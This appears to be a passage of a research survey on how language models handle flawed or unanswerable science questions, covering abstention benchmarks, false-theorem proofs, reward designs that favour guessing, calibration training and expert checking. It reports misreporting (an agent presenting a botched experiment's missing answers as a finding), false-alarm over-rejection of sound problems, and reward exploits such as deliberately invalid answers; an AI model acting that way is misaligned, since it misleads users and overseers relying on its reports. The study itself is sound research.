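GPT-4 first answered about 0.46 seconds, which in effect assumes a coefficient of friction of $\mu = 1$, and added that the real time could be much longer. When asked to work step by step, it gave the formula and said that the coefficient was missing. When told to assume a value, it chose 0.6 and got 0.76 seconds, which the researchers accepted. But they give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range. At 0.4 the driver needs 1.14 seconds, so the cup would slide off if the driver took only 0.76. The formula with a note about the missing coefficient was a better reply than either number.

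o3-mini had trouble with an ambiguity of this kind in one of the textbook problems. Air starts at a "gauge pressure" (pressure above that of the atmosphere) of 103.0 kPa and expands to "a pressure" of 101.3 kPa. In four attempts o3-mini took the second figure as the actual pressure and got 5.6 kJ of work, matching the textbook. In the fifth it took the figure as another gauge pressure and got 1.8 J, about 3,000 times less. Bralin and Rebello counted the problem as unsolved but acknowledged that its wording may be to blame. A reader who saw only one attempt would have needed the model to state which reading it had chosen.

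### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of the science and mathematics questions by taking answerable problems, including some from GPQA, and deleting everything before the final question. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

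A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was unanswerable. This generous definition makes the low scores more striking, but it also gives a vague caveat as much credit as a request for the specific information that was missing. A small language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

Models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from, so the main difference within each pair was the reasoning training. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, although accuracy on answerable questions rose. The reasoning models often invented the information that a question left out.

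Increasing the reasoning budget of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. Model size also made little difference, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had some internal sense of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. Doubt in the written reasoning could have been a useful warning to users, but it isn't a reliable sign that a problem is flawed, because models such as s1.1 also question themselves at length on sound problems.

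Medicine was among the weakest areas. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, the models almost never abstained. GPT-5 did little better on the medical test described earlier, where "insufficient information" was the correct option.

### Contradictory and impossible problems

A contradiction is easy to miss when a solver can reach an answer without using all the data. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, a benchmark that mathematicians wrote, give a sound problem that shows how. A polynomial $f$ satisfies

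$$f(x+1) = 2f(x) - 5x \quad\text{and}\quad f(f(x)) = 25x + 30$$

and the task is to find $f(1)$. If $f$ had degree 2 or more, the highest power of $x$ would have twice as large a coefficient on the right of the first equation as on the left, which is impossible. So $f(x) = ax + b$, and matching coefficients gives $a = 5$ and $b = 5$. The answer is 10, and the second equation holds, since $5(5x+5)+5 = 25x+30$.

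If the 30 is changed to 31, no polynomial satisfies both equations, but a solver who stops after the first still gets 10. To find the contradiction, the solver has to check the second equation, which isn't needed to get 10.

Soohak also includes 99 problems with accidental flaws. Reviewers rejected them during the benchmark's construction because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer. A model gets credit only if it says that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, so a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics gets no credit.

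The Chinese open model GLM-5 did best, identifying the flaw in 49.5% of attempts, followed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 43.8% and GPT-5 at 43.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. Skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of these results. Gemini 3 Pro solved three times as many of Soohak's hard problems as GLM-5 (30% against 10%) but identified fewer flaws (41%).

GLM-5 identified the flaw at least once in three attempts in 74% of the problems, so asking again would often have produced a warning that the first reply lacked. Longer reasoning didn't help gpt-oss-120b identify flaws. When Son and colleagues gave it a higher reasoning setting and then a longer limit, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 19% to 30%, but the share of flawed problems it identified at least once fell from 61% to 56%.

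These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones can do much better. Yang and Wang reported in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 of the paper's physically impossible mechanics problems. Such problems may be easier to reject than other flawed questions because a full calculation exposes the conflict.

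### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove a false theorem has the false premise that a proof exists. Any "proof" a model gives must contain an invalid step, so these tests also measure how often models produce invalid arguments for a conclusion they were given.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false. A language model proposed each false version, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised it to make it plausible. One original problem asks for every function that satisfies a certain equation, and the only solution is the function that always equals zero. The altered version asks for a proof that another solution exists.

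GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original problem and 22% when it had solved it. Lack of ability therefore explains only some of the false proofs.

Stated confidence was little help in finding the false proofs. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each problem from two Qwen models and kept the one with the highest or the lowest confidence. The best result came from keeping Qwen3-235B's least confident reply, which lowered its rate of false proofs by 6.4 points from 65%. In another test, the researchers made it look as if the model had proposed the false theorem earlier in the conversation, and the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. This is a bad sign for systems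 that generate their own conjectures and try to prove them.

BrokenArXiv tests models on false statements in research mathematics. The team behind the mathematics testing platform MathArena altered statements from the abstracts of papers that appeared between February and April 2026 to make them false (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). A model passes if its response identifies the statement as false or acknowledges that the model can't prove it. The table compares the results with those on ArXivMath, the same team's set of sound research questions with definite answers.

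| Model | Sound research questions solved | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did about equally well on the sound questions, but GPT-5.4 passed more than twice as often on the false statements. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 7 points on sound questions and by 34 points on false statements. The 34-point rise is too large to be explained by mathematical ability alone, so OpenAI probably changed something that affects how readily the model accepts a premise. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all five models tested.

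A model can pass BrokenArXiv by getting stuck on the proof and saying so. A competent student would do the same, even though a request for a proof may imply that one exists and the student would begin by trusting the teacher.

Yang and Wang, reviewing earlier premise-critique tests, report that models seldom object to a flawed premise unprompted but do so more often when told to check for one. In BrokenMath, an instruction to validate the problem before solving it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34 points. Users who suspect a flaw can give such an instruction, but confident errors do the most harm to users who don't suspect one.

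### Questions that science has not settled

Models did better on questions with no known answer than on any other kind in AbstentionBench, and were close to perfect on one such set, Known Unknowns. This is encouraging, but a model can recall from its training texts that a famous question is open.

Narrower disputes are probably harder for models to handle. A paper may claim that a protein activates a gene without mentioning the studies that disagree, and a model that has learned the claim may repeat it as fact. Results from BIOME-Bench suggest this, since models tended not to choose the vaguer "regulates", although the test didn't include questions about how strong the evidence was.

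Scientific knowledge also changes after a model's training ends. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended, so a confident reply from memory would be out of date. Models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less on these questions.

A good test of this ability must also include settled questions. A model that answered "the evidence is mixed" every time would score perfectly on open questions, but it would be wrong about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Even on an open question, "nobody knows" is a poor reply if the evidence strongly favours one answer. AbstentionBench defines abstention so broadly that it can't distinguish that reply from a careful account of the evidence.

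### When silent repair is helpful

Suppose a student asks how many moles are in 36 g of water, "given its molar mass of 18 kg/mol". The literal answer is 0.002, but the student obviously meant 18 g/mol, so the useful answer is 2. Rejecting the question would be pedantic, and silently correcting the unit gives the student what they wanted. Many of the accidental flaws in HLE's questions were notation slips like this one.

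A model can reasonably correct a question without telling the user when only one correction is plausible and the user loses nothing by not hearing about it. The compound whose percentages add up to 107% has more than one plausible correction, so a model that silently picks one is guessing. If the oxygen figure should be 53%, the simplest formula is CH₂O. If the carbon figure should be 33%, it is about C₃H₈O₄.

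The water question can fail the second condition. If the student has also typed 18 kg/mol into a spreadsheet, every later result will be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and a correct answer to this question won't reveal the error. In a laboratory, an odd number may mean an instrument is faulty. A short remark such as "taking the molar mass as 18 g/mol" takes a second or two to read, so a model should usually mention any repair that changes a number, a unit or an assumption. It can fix spelling and formatting without comment.

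Benchmarks grade silent repair differently. Petrov and colleagues prefer that a model state its correction, but they don't count a reply as a false proof if it proves the original theorem without mentioning the change. Most of DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement under the checking instruction came from replies like this. The same behaviour would be marked wrong on Soohak, which gives no credit for a definite answer that treats the problem as sound. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the benchmark requires it to disclose the correction, as well as on whether it noticed the flaw.

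### Why tests need sound questions too

A model that rejected every question would get a perfect score on a test made up only of flawed ones. On BrokenArXiv, for example, a model would get full marks by replying "I can't prove this" every time. Including sound questions exposes this strategy, because rejecting one counts as a false alarm. On Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of 30 impossible problems but also 14 of the 30 sound versions, so its rejections were no evidence that it had noticed a flaw.

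False alarms matter even when they are fairly rare, because most questions are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are flawed, and a model rejects 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It makes 45 correct rejections and 95 false alarms, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. A user would soon learn to ignore its rejections. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom abstained when they should have answered.

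Testing a model on the sound version of a problem also shows whether it could have solved the problem. A model that fails on both versions may not understand the subject, while one that solves the sound version but accepts the flawed one had the necessary knowledge and didn't check the premise. Petrov and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they gave the models the original problems too.

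The sound and flawed versions of a question should look alike, ideally differing in a single number or assumption. Deleting all the background from a question, as in parts of AbstentionBench, can leave a fragment that is obviously incomplete. A model could learn to reject fragments and still accept a full page of data with one impossible value in it.

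## Why training and grading reward confident answers

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models answer questions they should decline and state high confidence in wrong answers. Benchmarks reward guessing, people may prefer an assured tone, reinforcement learning often rewards only correct answers, and models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own.

### The guessing argument

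*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blames the way benchmarks award points. Its argument has four premises:

1. A model that has only learned to predict text will make some factual errors.
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
3. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.
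4. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores.

If all four are true, development favours models that guess, even when later training could have taught them to abstain.

The first premise rests on a theorem about using a language model to test whether a statement is valid. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least about twice the test's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the test can't do well on the ones missing from the training text. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This applies to a model trained only to predict text. Later training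 could in principle make it answer only the questions it can get right.

The number of tendons supported by a bone in a hummingbird's tail is a fact of this kind, but a physics derivation isn't, because it follows from rules that the training text may repeat thousands of times. The theory also covers errors by models that are badly suited to a task, but there is no figure like the 20% for those errors.

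For the second premise, the paper examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA and HLE, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, an abstention could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, adds that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more.

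The third premise is simple arithmetic, and results from two OpenAI models show its effect. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns of the table give the score per 100 questions when each wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 3 points. The models weren't told about any penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
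|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

The fourth premise has the least support. Both papers document what benchmarks reward, but neither measures how much those rewards influence developers' decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model scored lower on accuracy, so accuracy can't be the only thing OpenAI considers.

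Accuracy grading explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it states 95% confidence. On HLE, a correct guess earns the same point whether the model gives it 20% or 95% confidence, so the accuracy score doesn't reward exaggerated confidence.

### Stating the penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in each question, with an instruction to answer only if the model's chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$, so following the instruction gives the best expected score. Wang and colleagues used the same rule but wrote the penalty as $\lambda$, which makes the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

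With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering. One that is 70% likely to be right loses $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 = 0.2$ points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Many exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers, and the candidates knew the rule. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and a level of caution that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the penalty lets the same model do well under all of them.

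Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026. They used an equivalent scheme in which an abstention earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns nothing, then converted the scores. Stating a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 raised the net score from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4 and from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5.

They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would have rejected it. With a stated rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

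The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-answer check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. SimpleQA tests factual recall, while the models that Wang and colleagues tested on harder science hardly adjusted.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating a penalty for wrong answers also makes a benchmark less like ordinary use, because users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow the rule in tests and still guess when a chemist asks a question without stating a penalty.

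### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate example conversations and then train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound confident, the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

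*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two explanations for overconfidence. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often favour high-confidence replies, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's probability on the preferred answer and leaves too little for alternatives that may be correct.

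One comparison tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each in its base version, which had only learned to predict text, and its finished chat version. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and confidence was measured from the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. From base to chat version, average calibration error rose from 6% to 22%, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Of the 16-point increase in calibration error, 13 points appeared even when the chat version was given a plain prompt without the usual markers for user and assistant turns.

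The researchers also tested the models' stated confidence, which letter probabilities don't measure, by showing them each of the four options in turn and asking for the percentage chance that it was right. Average calibration error was 39% for the base versions and 61% for the chat versions. These figures are so high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that is confident in every option it is shown does very badly.

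The comparison shows harm from the later training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of imitating example conversations. The harm also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error, measured by letter probabilities, rose from 6% to 11%, while the smallest Gemma model's rose from 6% to 42%. If preference training is responsible, its effect must depend heavily on the model and the details of the training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also credits preference training with making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

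### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of response that are rewarded more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation. This training encourages the model to guess when it is unsure, because a confident error and an abstention both get 0.

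In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

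On ordinary HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Calibration error fell from 53% to 37%, but only because the model got more answers right. It stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time, so its calibration error was about equal to its share of wrong answers.

On GPQA, which was outside the training data, accuracy stayed at 39.5% while calibration error rose from 51% to 60%, so average confidence must have risen from roughly 90% to nearly 100%. Across six sets of questions outside the training data, including GPQA, average calibration error rose from 40% to 46%.

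The same paper contains evidence that this effect isn't general. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2, another small model, average calibration error outside the training data was 48% both before and after. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 28% to 29%. The researchers also asked for confidence scores only during testing, not during training, so the near-constant 100% may partly reflect the model's lack of practice at giving them.

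Evidence from larger models is also mixed. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 4%, against 15% for the six chat models. The groups differed in much more than their use of reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be attributed to that alone, but it does make it hard to argue that reasoning training always produces overconfidence. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models before and after reasoning training, and both abstained less afterward. Training that rewards only correctness doesn't reward expressing doubt, but how much harm this does depends on the model and its other training.

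### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They showed a model a question and a candidate answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The candidate answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They did this for every option on each MMLU question, so the answers attributed to the model included ones it would not have chosen.

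Models were more confident in the answers presented as their own. The table shows how many points higher their confidence and calibration error were in that version.

| How the researchers asked | Confidence, six open models | Calibration error, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +16 | +10 | +8 | +8 |
| Percentage | +18 | +18 | +11 | +9 |
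| Label from "very low" to "very high" | +27 | +26 | +22 | +11 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the open models' confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%. The models were overconfident in both cases, but less so about the user's answers, which is the opposite of what flattery would produce.

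The researchers suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That inference would be reasonable if the model had produced the answer itself, but the researchers had planted most of the answers. GPT-4o was similarly more overconfident on expert chemistry questions after answering them than when it only predicted how many it could answer.

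The prompts also differed in that one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the gap could come from that wording instead of the answer's position. The effect varies in size, and the difference in stated percentages was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Users can apply this finding without retraining the model, by pasting its answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. For GPT-5.2, moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by about 9 points. But this may not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the move changed confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts overall, although models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when presented as their own and almost none when presented as the user's. They tested school mathematics,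 common misconceptions and MMLU, but no research-level science.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A direct remedy is to make the reward depend on stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained models to give a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A wrong answer at 95% confidence earns about −0.90, and the same answer at 10% earns −0.01. If the answer's real chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

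$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect reward by giving a worthless answer at 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, can have the same effect even when combined with the correctness term, because it penalizes honest uncertainty more heavily than the Brier penalty does. It led a model to give deliberately invalid answers in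 an artificial guessing game, but not on HotpotQA.

On HotpotQA, training with the combined reward cut calibration error to 3%, compared with 37% for training on correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy (62% and 63%). In one example, about the winner of an oceanography award, both models gave wrong names, but the model trained only on correctness gave 100% confidence and the one trained with the combined reward gave 25%.

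GPQA is the best test of whether the benefit extends to hard science, because neither training set contained its questions. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 39.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
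| Mathematics, correctness only | 50.0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 43.3% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, combined reward after practice on worked examples | 32.6% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The combined reward removed most of the overconfidence on these questions, but the models' stated confidence still barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Stating 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than the 0.26 and 0.27 in the table. The last model scored better than 0.25, but its accuracy was so low that stating 33% every time would have scored slightly better. It sometimes found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer box. This error came from its mathematics training, and a line in the prompt partly corrected it.

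Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train only the confidence statement. The model answers a question, and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each possible confidence score from 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the probability of score $i$, the training minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. It is lowest when all the probability is on the confidence score closest to the real chance of being right. The method requires only labels for whether each answer was correct, so nobody has to work out in advance how confident the model should be.

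Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on five sets of questions. Average calibration error fell from 28% to 11% for Llama, from 38% to 29% for Qwen and from 44% to 19% for Ministral, and discrimination also improved. The gains were uneven outside the training data, and Qwen's calibration error on school mathematics stayed at 13%. The five sets cover trivia, common sense, misconceptions and school mathematics, so the results don't show whether the method works on research-level science.

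*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses general-knowledge questions to compare a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

Training on the same kind of scientific question as the test seems more promising, judging by Igoe and colleagues' results with Qwen3 on biological hypotheses, but it requires many questions with known answers.

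### Differences between leading models

In late 2026, equally accurate models can differ widely in how overconfident they are, so confident errors depend on more than how much a model knows. Two models tied at 46% accuracy on HLE have calibration errors of 20% and 51%. Among leading models, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 69%. Developers' choices probably account for much of this variation.

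Instructions can easily change how often a model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, its abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63% to 1.5%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. The additional answers were therefore right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave under the original instructions. The model could separate its better answers from its worse ones, but whether users benefited from this depended on the instructions.

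This also limits what comparisons between models can show. One model may abstain more than another because of its instructions or the time it spends reasoning, rather than its training rewards. Developers disclose too little to tell which is the cause, and the differences don't show that any developer wanted overconfidence. Caution may also reduce the number of right answers, as Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer on AA-Omniscience than the less cautious Claude Fable 5.1. That benchmark tests recall, so a low hallucination rate on it is weak evidence about a model's confidence in derivations.

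## Whether experts catch confident errors

A confident error does little harm if the reader notices it in time. For that to happen, the reader has to decide to check the answer, and the check has to find the mistake. If readers check a share $a$ of the wrong answers they receive, and a check finds the error with probability $d$, the chance that an error goes unnoticed is

$$u = 1 - a\,d$$

This is the same $u$ as in the cost model for unnoticed errors. A physicist whose checks find 90% of errors ($d = 0.9$), but who checks only one answer in five ($a = 0.2$), misses 82% of all errors ($u = 0.82$). Most studies of experts measure something close to $d$, because the experts know that their job is to find faults. In ordinary use, the more important factor may be $a$, which depends on how busy the reader is and how sure the answer sounds.

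### What GPQA implies about checking

The best-known evidence on $d$ comes from people who answered questions rather than checking answers. Specialists wrote GPQA's questions to be "Google-proof", and the results suggest that they succeeded. Experts got 65% right, while skilled non-experts who spent half an hour or more searching the web got 34%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* adds that the experts' score rises to 74% when questions they later recognised as flawed are excluded.

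Guessing among four options gets 25% right on average, so someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest would get $k + (1-k)/4$ right. By this formula, the non-experts' score is equivalent to knowing 12% of the answers, and the experts' score is equivalent to knowing 53%.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 such questions right. A reader with accuracy $r$ works out each answer independently and disputes the model's answer if the two differ. If the reader's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options and are unrelated to the model's, the reader disputes a share $1-r$ of the model's right answers and $1-(1-r)/3$ of its wrong ones.

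| Reader | Right answers disputed (of 80) | Wrong answers disputed (of 20) | Share of disputes that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser (25%) | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Skilled non-expert (34%) | 53 | 16 | 23% |
| Expert (65%) | 28 | 18 | 39% |
| Expert, flawed questions discounted (74%) | 21 | 18 | 47% |

The non-expert disputes 16 of the 20 wrong answers, and a random guesser would dispute 15, so half an hour of searching has barely helped the non-expert tell which answers are wrong. The expert does much better, mainly by disputing fewer right answers.

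Even so, most of the expert's disputes are mistaken, and that share grows as models improve. If the model gets 90 of the 100 questions right, an expert with 65% accuracy disputes about 9 wrong answers and 32 right ones. An expert who disagrees with a strong model on a question this hard therefore has reason to look again, but not yet to think the model is wrong.

The calculation leaves out the model's reasoning, which a reader would normally see. Following a derivation is often easier than finding one, so the reasoning could help the reader spot a mistake, but it could also lead the reader to accept one. The expert's record would be worse than the table suggests if the expert shares the model's misconceptions and so agrees with its wrong answers.

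The questions also exaggerate how hard it is for non-experts to check a scientific answer, because their writers tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. Anyone can easily look up many of the claims in a scientific answer, such as a boiling point. GPQA Diamond would exaggerate the difficulty further, because it kept only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The gap between the two groups is therefore partly a result of the selection.

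### Outside one's own specialty

A chemist reading about another branch of chemistry falls somewhere between GPQA's experts and its non-experts. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical explanations that includes drawings of molecules, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions before seeing the evidence in the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% on the questions in his own domain. This is only one chemist's result, but the contrast suggests that asking a chemist is poor advice unless the chemist works on the kind of reaction in question.

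The chemists did much better as a group, with at least five of the eight choosing the benchmark's answer on 94.0% of the questions. If each chemist had independently had a 73.3% chance of choosing it on every question, at least five would have done so on only about 86%. One would expect the higher figure if the chemists had different specialties and each tended to miss questions outside their own.

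The chemists also tended to make different mistakes. On 414 questions, two or three of them were wrong, and in 77.5% of those cases they picked different wrong options. Language models often make the same mistake, as they did on the worst questions in the radiology study, so a second chemist is likely to be a more independent check than a second model, though slower and more expensive.

### What expert graders object to

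Grading panels show which faults specialists find when they read a model's answers closely. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) assembled 12 experts on cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have studied cuprates since 1986 and still disagree about why they superconduct. The panel wrote 67 questions about the experimental literature and put them to six AI systems in December 2024.

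Nine of the experts each graded the written answers to some of the questions, without knowing which system had produced each one. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (good) on balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and support from evidence. Two systems that answered from a collection of 1,726 experimental papers generally scored higher than four that searched the web.

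All six systems did well on questions with a definite number for an answer, such as the chemical composition at which a known change in one cuprate's electrons occurs. Their faults appeared when the answer required judgement about the literature:

- Systems cited early evidence for one form of electron pairing ("s-wave") in some cuprates without mentioning later papers that revised the conclusion.
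- Some reasonable statements came with citations to papers on unrelated materials.
- Systems presented speculative interpretations as though the field had accepted them.
- Asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a kind of phase change at absolute zero, the best systems gave only a few of the ten lines of evidence that the panel expected.

Only the unrelated citations would be easy for a non-expert to find. A list of four correct pieces of evidence looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the other six. The experts also found that the answers tended to sound authoritative, and they warned that even small inaccuracies could mislead non-experts.

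These grades can't be used to calculate the share of errors that experts catch. A mark of 0 for balance doesn't mean any statement was false, and nobody had planted known errors for the graders to find. An expert on one side of a dispute may also mark down an answer that favours the other side. The systems are also two years old, and several panel members had noticed better text from newer models by the time they wrote the paper.

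### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has run a similar test on newer models. Its staff give models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project or running a pilot experiment, and grade the results against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still counted every task as failed, because somebody would have to find and fix the remaining faults.

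The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one confident error, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The count was correct, and someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Researchers who run such experiments know that a missing answer often means the setup was wrong.

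*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard. Even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short, so a high benchmark score did not guarantee work that Epoch's staff would accept.

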